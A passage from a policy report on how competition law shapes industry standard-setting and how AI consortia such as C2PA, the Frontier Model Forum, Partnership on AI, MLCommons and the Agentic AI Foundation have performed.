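The ruling gives a standards body a strong financial reason to adopt fairly inexpensive precautions. It can bar members from interpreting rules that affect their employers' competitors, have a second person check each answer, and publish the answers. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior* (2011) recommends balancing interests on committees and fully disclosing members' personal interests. Disclosure alone might not have helped Hydrolevel, since James's employer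 was presumably already known. ASME also needed a rule barring him and his allies from handling the question.

### Allied Tube: packing the meeting

James and the chairman worked in private, but in another case a company defeated a competitor's product in an open vote without breaking the organisation's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American governments adopt as law with little change. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubing, known as conduit. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the code allow plastic too.

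One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met others in the steel industry to plan how to defeat the proposal. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), they agreed to pack the meeting with new members recruited only to vote against plastic conduit.

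The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their membership, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to overturn the vote because the steel group had got around the rules without violating them.

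Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. The jurors accepted that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic conduit might have given off toxic fumes in tall buildings. But the jurors found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process and could have opposed plastic conduit in ways that restricted competition less.

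The trial judge overturned the verdict under the Noerr doctrine because he thought the association was similar to a legislature. The doctrine protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even when they want the lobbying to hurt a competitor. The court of appeals disagreed with the judge, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two in June 1988. It held that the doctrine does not protect a company that helps decide a private association's product standard and has a financial interest in it, at least when the association includes market participants and the harm comes from the standard's own effect on the market. Obeying the association's rules was not a sufficient defence, because those rules might fail to prevent biased decisions.

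A consortium therefore has to guard against voting abuses that its own rules permit. It could require people to join well before a vote, give each company one vote however many employees attend, or let a meeting send back an expert panel's proposal only for stated technical reasons. An AI developer might likewise sincerely believe that a competitor's method is unsafe and also profit from banning it. Allied was held liable despite its sincere belief, and a consortium should test such beliefs against evidence, whatever the motive.

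### How competition law treats joint rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, without examining their effects. They usually judge joint standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. For example, a shared test might help customers compare AI models but also keep some good models off the market.

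A safety benefit does not necessarily justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding between engineers by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason concerns effects on competition. An agreement between AI companies to slow development for safety's sake could face the same objection.

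Rivals can also use cooperation on safety to avoid improving it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls through what they had presented as joint research. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

Congress has reduced the legal risk for some standards bodies. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 confirms that courts should apply the rule of reason to their standards work. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of this work is normally liable only for actual damages, instead of triple damages, for conduct the notice covers. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus, so three AI companies writing rules by themselves would not qualify.

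The act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. It also does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or unnecessary exchanges of information about costs or prices. An older law, which Congress passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, gives similar protection to joint research ventures and their members. It could suit companies that want to study AI safety together, but an agreement to delay products would not count as research under it.

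Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan they describe. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A letter offers some reassurance, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position. In 2015 the department said it would not challenge new patent rules at IEEE, an engineers' standards body. In 2020, under different leadership, it warned that those rules might discourage innovation.

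There has been little general guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines. The agencies began an inquiry in February 2026 but had not issued a replacement by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The old guidelines would probably have given the largest AI developers little assurance anyway, because the main "safety zone" covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market.

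Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits reach consumers and could not be achieved with fewer restrictions. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement normally raises no problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A consortium that compels its members to follow safety rules would fail the last condition, so it would need a closer assessment. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because German carmakers had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

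### The dispute over an AI waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to the developers, common safety standards among leading developers, and cooperation between democratic and authoritarian governments. He wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

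The next day, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the real dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect (The Straits Times quotes his blog post). Cohere competes with these companies and would prefer not to follow rules they write. But the example of the $20 million test suggests that smaller developers have good reason to worry even if the large ones are sincere.

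Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on 15 September, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. A month earlier, in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition between model developers, the race Amodei wanted to slow down, "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as a good sign.

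Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, took a different position from Anthropic, telling a briefing the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. He compared their talks to cooperation between airlines, according to Bloomberg's report of the briefing, carried by NDTV Profit as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* suggests that the talks concerned safety work rather than an agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei may therefore have disagreed less about the law than about what they wanted the companies to do.

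Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar distinction between sharing technical information about threats, which American agencies approved for cybersecurity in 2014, and coordinating the pace of development. The two carry different legal risks.

| What rival developers do together | Probable treatment under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share technical reports of attacks or model failures | Low risk if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
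| Write a common safety test | Rule of reason: the outcome depends on the test's effects and the fairness of the process |
| Agree when to release models or how quickly to improve them | High risk, even if they sincerely want to prevent harm |
| Lobby together for a law that slows everyone down | Generally protected by the Noerr doctrine |

The last row describes a way to slow development without a private agreement. If Congress limited the pace of development, each company would only have to obey the law. Elected officials, rather than companies that might profit from less competition, would also decide how much competition to give up.

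Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, which would cover a coordinated slowdown as well as conversations. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower bill that would protect the sharing of information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. A source told Bloomberg that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill.

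The Justice Department has been cautious. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said his team discussed AI companies' collaboration "every single day" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In September Stanley Woodward, by then running the division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Mondaq says the department was reportedly considering new guidance. On 3 December the department published guidance on AI, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes this as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes, which is a different subject from collaboration.

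The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most of them also opposed an exemption. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), many would welcome guidance or faster business review letters instead. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another cited the 1978 engineers' case and doubted that agencies or courts should trade off competition against safety at all.

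However, private parties can bring antitrust cases themselves, and guidance such as a letter from the Justice Department might influence the judge but wouldn't prevent the lawsuit. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit has already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. Existing law therefore seems adequate for sharing information and writing tests, but companies that want to agree on a slowdown would need an act of Congress to be reasonably safe.

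### Who attends and who decides

Huang and Siddarth wanted to prevent capture by having people with a broad range of interests set the standards. But broad membership did not protect the National Fire Protection Association from a small group. The association's more than 31,500 members represented firefighters, doctors, insurers, unions, universities and governments as well as industry. Only 784 votes were cast on plastic conduit, equal to about 2.5% of the membership, and 29% of those votes came from recruits whose attendance the steel group had paid for.

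AI standards committees have similar problems. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence, reported in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the roughly 140 members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, while civil society supplied about 9%. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described companies paying for far more committee time than charities could afford. Neither source measures how often companies got their way, and some industry experts may argue for strict rules, but people who cannot attend have little chance of changing a draft.

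The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, tries to ensure balance by saying that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. But uneven attendance can still give one group a larger share of the votes. Suppose a committee has four members each from AI developers, business customers and civil society. If the developers always attend and the others come half the time, the developers have four of the eight votes at a typical meeting. Paying the other members for their time would help. The committee could also require a majority within each group, much as the CA/Browser Forum counts the votes of certificate authorities and browser makers separately, although each group could then block a necessary rule.

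Publishing drafts lets outsiders spot mistakes and self-serving rules. Hydrolevel might have responded much sooner if ASME had published its answer. But companies are better able than others to study and comment on drafts. In a 2006 study of American federal regulations, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that businesses submitted more than half of the public comments, and that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. A consortium may well do worse than these agencies, which have more staff and stronger legal duties to consider everyone's comments.

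Internal appeals failed in both Supreme Court cases. ASME's investigators missed the most important fact, and the fire association's board asked only whether anyone had broken its rules. An appeals panel would need independent members, access to documents and the power to reconsider the decision itself. It would also need to act quickly. Hydrolevel won in the Supreme Court more than eleven years after ASME's letter, and by then the company was out of business.

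Outside money can make a body less dependent on the companies it oversees. A compulsory levy on public companies funds the board that inspects American auditors, so no audit firm can withdraw the money in protest. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organisation to test powerful models before release, and expected industry to provide most of the money. Companies could still pay for such a body without controlling it if the law set their contributions and somebody else appointed its leaders.

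Competition law helps least when companies capture a consortium to keep its safety rules weak. Hydrolevel and Indian Head could sue because a standard had cost them sales, but a lax safety test may not cost any competitor sales, so the people it endangers usually have no antitrust claim. They have to rely on their representatives on the committee or on a government willing to overrule the committee's decision.

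## What consortia for AI models have delivered

AI companies already belong to several consortia, some of which have existed long enough to have a record. For each, it matters what shared good it supplies, who belongs, how it makes decisions, what happens to members that break its rules, and what evidence there is that anyone uses its output. If the older bodies are a guide, AI companies will probably be quick to adopt formats that make their products compatible, but will follow rules poorly when the rules cost them money and nobody can penalise them.

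### Signed records of where content came from

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a format for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded the coalition in 2021. Its steering committee also includes Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

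A camera, editing program or AI image generator that supports C2PA lists facts about the file, such as which tool made it and whether that tool used AI. It then computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture. It signs the list and the hash with a secret key and stores the signed record in the file. Software that later opens the file recomputes the hash to see whether it matches, and checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

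A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have signed something false. In September 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure feature to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

Removing a record is much easier than forging one. A screenshot doesn't carry it, and many social platforms strip all embedded data from uploaded files, which saves space and can protect private details such as the user's location. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* describes this as an automatic step that isn't aimed at C2PA. Magnet Forensics' *C2PA and media authentication* warns that a single program that doesn't support the format can permanently break the chain of records. Someone who wants to pass off an AI-made picture as real can delete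 the record, and the result looks like any picture that never had one. C2PA's partial remedy is an invisible watermark in the picture that leads to a copy of the record in a database, but this helps only if the platform looks for the watermark.

In an October 2025 test, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it. Some of the companies that failed to show the label belonged to C2PA, the body that promotes it. The newspaper's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, lists Google, Meta and TikTok among C2PA's hundreds of members.

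Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Indicator tested the platforms again in March 2026 and still found significant gaps, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records to mark their images. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its generator uses a simpler IPTC field, which those three platforms apparently don't check. So even the coordination problem is only partly solved.

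Getting platforms to preserve and display the records is harder, because platforms pay for this while viewers and news publishers get most of the benefit. C2PA can withdraw trust from a product that signs records carelessly, much as browser makers do with certificate authorities, but it has no comparable power over a platform that removes the records. A California law will give the state some such power from January 2027. It will require large platforms to show users whether a file carries such a record, and forbid them from knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible.

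### Signals that tell crawlers what they may use

Since 1994 websites have used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. They can't use it to specify what may be done with the pages a crawler collects. A publisher that wants to appear in search results but keep its articles out of AI training has to identify and block each AI company's crawler by name. That doesn't work if a company uses the same crawler for both purposes.

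The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is trying to develop a better way for websites to signal how AI may use their content. Under its charter, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* working group is to define a common vocabulary for these preferences and a way to attach them to content. A site could, for instance, send a short note with each page stating that nobody may use the page to train AI models.

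Progress has been slow. The vocabulary and the method of attachment were both due in August 2026, but a July copy of the IETF page lists the attachment draft as expired. Keller and Thomson (2026) published a vocabulary draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary*, in August with a warning that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus. Minutes from the IETF (2026) record a complaint in March that the group got things done at its special meetings but did little between them.

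The main dispute concerned search engines that answer questions directly. Publishers want to refuse this use of their articles without disappearing from ordinary results, while search companies have a lot of money at stake in the answers. The editors took the disputed wording on search and AI output out of the drafts to concentrate on terms that people could agree on, according to other IETF minutes. The first version may therefore leave out the use that now worries many publishers most. The dispute resembles the pattern Simcoe found in the IETF's earlier work, where commercial conflict delayed agreement.

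Even a finished standard would only let sites state a preference. According to the same minutes, the group is not creating any technical means of enforcement, and its signals will work like robots.txt. A crawler can read a preference and copy the page anyway, and the site may never find out, especially if the crawler disguises itself as an ordinary visitor.

Crawlers have a poor record of complying with robots.txt. In 2025, Taein Kim, Emily Wenger and colleagues at Duke University studied crawlers on the university's websites and found that crawlers complied less as the instructions became stricter. Some kinds, including those that gather pages for AI search, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit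 profits from publishers' alarm, but the Duke researchers had no such interest and also found poor compliance.

American law has given robots.txt little support so far. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed its robots.txt instructions, which he compared to a "keep off the grass" sign. The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which developers that sign the copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt. However, Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

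### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the risks of the most capable AI models, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

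The Frontier Model Forum also once planned to hear from outsiders through an advisory board. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) reported that the board would follow within months, and a 2024 copy of the Forum's *Our mission* still included the plan. The 2026 version doesn't mention the board. The Forum therefore has little protection against the kind of capture in which companies keep their own safety rules weak.

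The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires member companies to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of their models, support outside research, and promise at least three years of funding. They must also have a safety review process that could delay a model or take it out of use. But a company can meet this last condition without ever delaying a model, and the criteria set out no penalty for a member that stops meeting them.

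#### Sharing warnings

The Frontier Model Forum's most substantial achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all six members signed in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The Forum had already tested the idea by arranging for researchers at other members to receive notice of jailbreaks that Anthropic was about to publish.

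Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, says members may use the information they receive only for purposes such as detecting attacks, testing models and improving safeguards. These limits make it less risky for a company to reveal a weakness, because rivals may not use the information to build a better product. The brief also warns governments not to attach legal reporting duties to what companies share voluntarily, because companies would then share less. That is probably true, but without such duties regulators don't learn what the companies know.

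A small group can make this kind of exchange work. Suppose each of the six members finds one jailbreak a year. Sharing it takes 0.2 units of staff time and saves each of the other five members 0.3. A member that shares receives five reports worth 1.5 in total, for a net gain of 1.3. A member that withholds its report saves 0.2, but loses the 1.5 if the others notice and cut it off. The agreement is voluntary, though, and the Forum has not described any minimum contribution, so enforcement depends on members noticing who never shares.

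It is hard to tell how much the Frontier Model Forum's members have shared. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that these helped make their systems safer. The May brief repeats the claim. Neither gives figures or an example of a danger that a member avoided, and no outsider has checked. The Forum may have good reasons to keep details secret, but it could publish the number of reports without helping an attacker. In February it also planned to try sharing with other developers, and in May it was still planning to.

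The best outside evidence that members use the channel concerns a commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals who train cheaper models on the answers of American models. Detecting this copying can help safety, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects the companies' revenue, so they would have had reason to cooperate even if safety were no concern.

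#### Guidance and research money

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. Their subjects include how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, when to bring in outside assessors, and how to keep AI agents secure. The documents are public goods, since other developers can read them for free. They describe good practice but don't oblige anyone to follow it.

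Safety practices still vary widely among Forum members. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta received a D, as did xAI, which isn't a member. Such grades depend a good deal on the judges' priorities, but a gap this wide suggests that joining the Forum does not bring a company up to its peers' standard.

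The Forum also started a fund for outside research into AI safety in 2023, with more than $10 million from its members and other donors. The fund was still making grants in December 2025, but the sum looks very small for research that brings developers no commercial advantage. It is less than the $14 million that the Wellcome Trust alone promised to the SNP Consortium in 1999, and the companies behind the Forum are far richer than the drug companies in that consortium were.

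### Guidance from a broader membership

Partnership on AI comes closer to the broad body that Huang and Siddarth wanted. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. It now has more than 100 partners, many of them charities, universities and news organisations. Its board includes people from companies and non-profits.

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published guidance on deploying foundation models safely. A developer specified its type of model and how it planned to release it, and received up to 22 recommendations. The guidance advised developers of the most capable models to release them in stages and restrict access until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

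The Partnership's guidance was a request for restraint that it could not enforce. In July 2024 Meta, one of the partners, published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its most capable model at the time, which let anyone download and modify it. Meta had tested the model and could reasonably say that it had managed the risks. The guidance set no threshold for judging whether it had, and nobody at the Partnership had the authority to decide.

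There is more evidence that organisations have used the Partnership's other 2023 guidance, on AI-made images, sound and video. Companies and media organisations that endorsed it, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, agreed to report on how they applied it, and more than a dozen have published case studies. Each organisation wrote its own account and chose its own example, but outsiders can still examine them. There is little comparable evidence for the deployment guidance.

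Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking and that it had not seen the organisation change the attitudes of its member companies.

### A common safety test

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, is known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how quickly computers train and run AI models. Chip makers eagerly report their MLPerf results because good scores help sell chips. In December 2024 MLCommons also released AILuminate, which tests how safely chat systems answer. AILuminate could show whether testing by a consortium also works when the results might embarrass the companies whose systems are tested.

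According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the test covers twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, but the official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private so that nobody can train a model to pass the test. Several AI models judge the answers against a written standard.

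Each system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, most of which are set relative to a reference drawn from small, freely available models. If the reference gives 100 unacceptable answers on the official test, a system that gives between 50 and 150 is graded Good, and one that gives fewer than 50 is graded Very Good. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, of fewer than one unacceptable answer in 1,000. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* therefore cautions that a good grade means lower risk than the reference, not that the system is free of risk.

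The prompts are also simpler than real conversations. MLCommons wrote them to be clear and easy to assess, and acknowledges "considerable variance" between test results and actual behaviour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a draft jailbreak test that MLCommons released in 2025, safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average across 39 text models.

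MLCommons publishes AILuminate results for the systems it tests in English and French, so outsiders such as Stanford's researchers can use them. A developer can't suppress a bad comparison as easily as it could omit a weak result from its own report. But the leading developers' safety reports still rely mainly on tests that they chose or designed themselves. Although AILuminate provides information that would otherwise be scarce, it doesn't yet put much pressure on anyone, because nobody requires a minimum grade and buyers who care mostly about price or ability can ignore the grades.

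### Common protocols for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to search a company's files or run code. The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 to look after shared software for agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for text files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents.

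Companies pay to join at different levels. Redmond Channel Partner's *Linux Foundation Unites Major Tech Firms* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the top tier, and Cisco, IBM and Oracle lower down. According to Particle.news' *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation*, technical committees, rather than the paying companies, decide how each project develops. This reassures users that a large member can't simply buy a change in the protocol, although large companies also employ many of the engineers on such committees.

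The protocol has spread quickly. By the time the Agentic AI Foundation opened, developers had created more than 10,000 servers that use it, and rival products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it, according to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation*. Another 97 members joined the foundation within a few months. No one had to threaten companies into adopting the protocol, because a company that doesn't support it can't connect its product to the tools that others have built for it.

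The Agentic AI Foundation can't claim much credit for the adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because most of it came before the foundation existed. The foundation says its neutral governance made it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to work together on MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show buttons and charts inside a conversation. But engineers from the two companies had published the proposal in November 2025, before the foundation began. Neutral ownership will matter more if the two companies ever disagree about the protocol's direction.

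Developers have been much slower to adopt the protocol's safer features. In October 2025 the security company Astrix examined about 5,200 open-source servers that use the protocol. More than half relied on long-lived keys or passwords, which a thief can keep using until somebody cancels them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which issues temporary permissions and is the preferred method in the protocol's specification. Astrix sells protection against such weaknesses, and many of these servers are hobby projects. Still, the protocol seems to have been more successful at making servers compatible than at making them secure, since an incompatible server fails at once but an insecure one works normally until someone attacks it.

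### Assessing compliance once

The Appia Foundation is the newest of these bodies. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 17 June 2026 as part of the Joint Development Foundation, an affiliate that gives groups a ready-made legal structure for writing specifications. Its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Mastercard and Siemens (Fagioli, *Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Back Linux Foundation's Appia AI Standards Initiative*).

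Appia wants to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. A standard might require a company to manage the risk that its model gives dangerous advice without specifying what counts as proof. Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks* describes two layers of specifications, one containing requirements and guidance and the other containing what an assessor needs to test them.

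Companies could then reuse the evidence. A bank that buys an AI product may now have to ask the seller, the model's developer and perhaps a cloud provider for separate assurances. If all of them accepted the same evidence, each would save money. The safety standard would then also bring a compatibility benefit, similar to the one that led manufacturers to accept a national boiler code. This gives Appia a better chance than a body that only asks for good behaviour.

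Appia is too new to have any results. The danger is that companies will choose criteria that are easy to meet. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as one of the institutions that society needs to evaluate powerful systems, but OpenAI will also sell products that Appia's criteria assess. Meeting those criteria won't automatically satisfy the law either. In Europe, for example, a private consortium's specification doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that official standards under the AI Act will.

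### Where companies follow and where they don't

As expected, rival developers adopted within months a protocol that made their products more useful, while platforms often discard content records, some crawlers ignore robots.txt, and Partnership on AI could only advise caution about releasing powerful models. Two projects show the same contrast internally. Many companies joined C2PA without displaying its records, and developers adopted the Model Context Protocol without its safer method of authorisation.

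Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum partly departs from this pattern, since each member could receive warnings without sharing its own. But sharing a jailbreak report takes little effort, and every member needs protection from the same attackers. If the members' own account is right, a small consortium can provide a modest shared benefit without formal penalties. That gives little reason to expect its members to accept more demanding commitments.

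None of the seven bodies can order a developer to delay or withdraw a model, so none has tested whether developers would obey such an order. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might set binding safety rules, which these consortia have not tried.

| Body | Shared good | Who belongs | How it decides | Penalty for breaking its rules | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | A format for signed content records | Hundreds of technology and media organisations | Steering committee, mostly of large companies | A product can lose its trusted status, but a platform can discard records freely | Many tools write records, but platforms often fail to show them |
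| IETF AI Preferences group | A vocabulary for signals to crawlers | Anyone who takes part | Rough consensus | None | No finished standard by August 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings, guidance and research money | Six large developers | Board of members' representatives | None published | Members report improvements without figures |
| Partnership on AI | Guidance on releasing models and on AI-made media | Companies, charities, universities and news organisations | Board from companies and non-profits | None for ignoring its guidance | Case studies on AI-made media, little on releasing models |
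| MLCommons | A common safety test | Companies and universities | Working groups of members and other experts | None for a poor grade | Public grades that outside researchers use |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Protocols and software for AI agents | Technology companies that pay by tier | Technical committee for each project | Incompatible products can't connect | More than 10,000 servers and support from rival products |
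| Appia Foundation | Criteria for assessing AI systems | Technology and industrial companies | Members, under the Joint Development Foundation's procedures | None announced | None yet |

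## Bodies proposed to govern foundation models

Existing AI consortia can't stop a developer from releasing a model. Since 2022 researchers and companies have proposed several bodies that would examine models more closely, and four of the designs are detailed enough to compare. The four bodies would do different work, but none would have a secure way to overrule a developer that refuses to cooperate.

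### A review board for research access

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, May 2022) proposed a board to handle requests from outside researchers who want to study a foundation model. The board would not handle decisions about selling a model to the public.

The process has five steps. A developer announces which models researchers may apply to study and which questions about them it considers most important. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, explaining the project, the access it needs and the precautions against misuse. At least three members of the board, including one from the developer, review the proposal, and the board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer then makes the final decision. If it approves the proposal, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

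A developer could provide that access by handing over the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), letting the researcher send the model questions over the internet, or running the researcher's tests itself. The board could therefore negotiate a compromise when a developer feared that someone would steal or misuse the weights.

A developer could reject the board's advice, but others would see that it had. Liang and colleagues also expected the reviewers to change some developers' minds by raising points they had missed. This would probably work well when a developer was merely overcautious. It would work less well for a study that might embarrass the developer, which would face only some criticism for refusing.

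Liang and colleagues wanted the board to have members from universities, companies and civil society, and thought the public would rightly distrust a board that developers dominated. They did not say who would pay for the board. Reviewing proposals would be cheap. If three people each spent two hours on a proposal, 1,000 proposals would take 6,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for three or four people. The computing time for approved projects could cost far more.

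### Huang and Siddarth's consortium

The consortium that Huang and Siddarth proposed in 2023 would need much more cooperation from developers for some duties than for others. It could do much of its monitoring of the models' effects with public data, and might build software to track whether the models are spreading misinformation. Auditors would need more help from developers, because Huang and Siddarth wanted them to examine records of how a developer had designed a model and chosen its data. The auditors could audit the model itself or a product that another company had built on it.

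The consortium would also write standards for what developers disclose, and build tools for filtering data and detecting machine-generated text. Companies would benefit from these shared tools, so they might be more willing to pay for them than for audits.

One organisation doesn't have to do all of this. Huang and Siddarth acknowledged that governments or independent auditors could carry out the audits, but in 2023 the AI auditing industry barely existed. That reason for combining the duties is weaker now that METR and other evaluators have agreements with leading developers.

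Huang and Siddarth named the Linguistic Data Consortium and the Partnership on AI as models for voluntary funding, and Britain's National Consortium of Intelligent Medical Imaging as an example of public funding. The Linguistic Data Consortium is a rather favourable example, because it supplies its members with language datasets they want for their own work. An auditor has no such product to withhold from a company that stops paying, and Huang and Siddarth gave their consortium no power to inspect a model without the developer's consent.

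### A consortium of evaluators

Later in 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues worked out the auditing part in much more detail in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They worried that if the law required an evaluation but let developers choose the evaluator, lenient evaluators would attract more customers, and strict ones would lose business until they relaxed their standards or closed.

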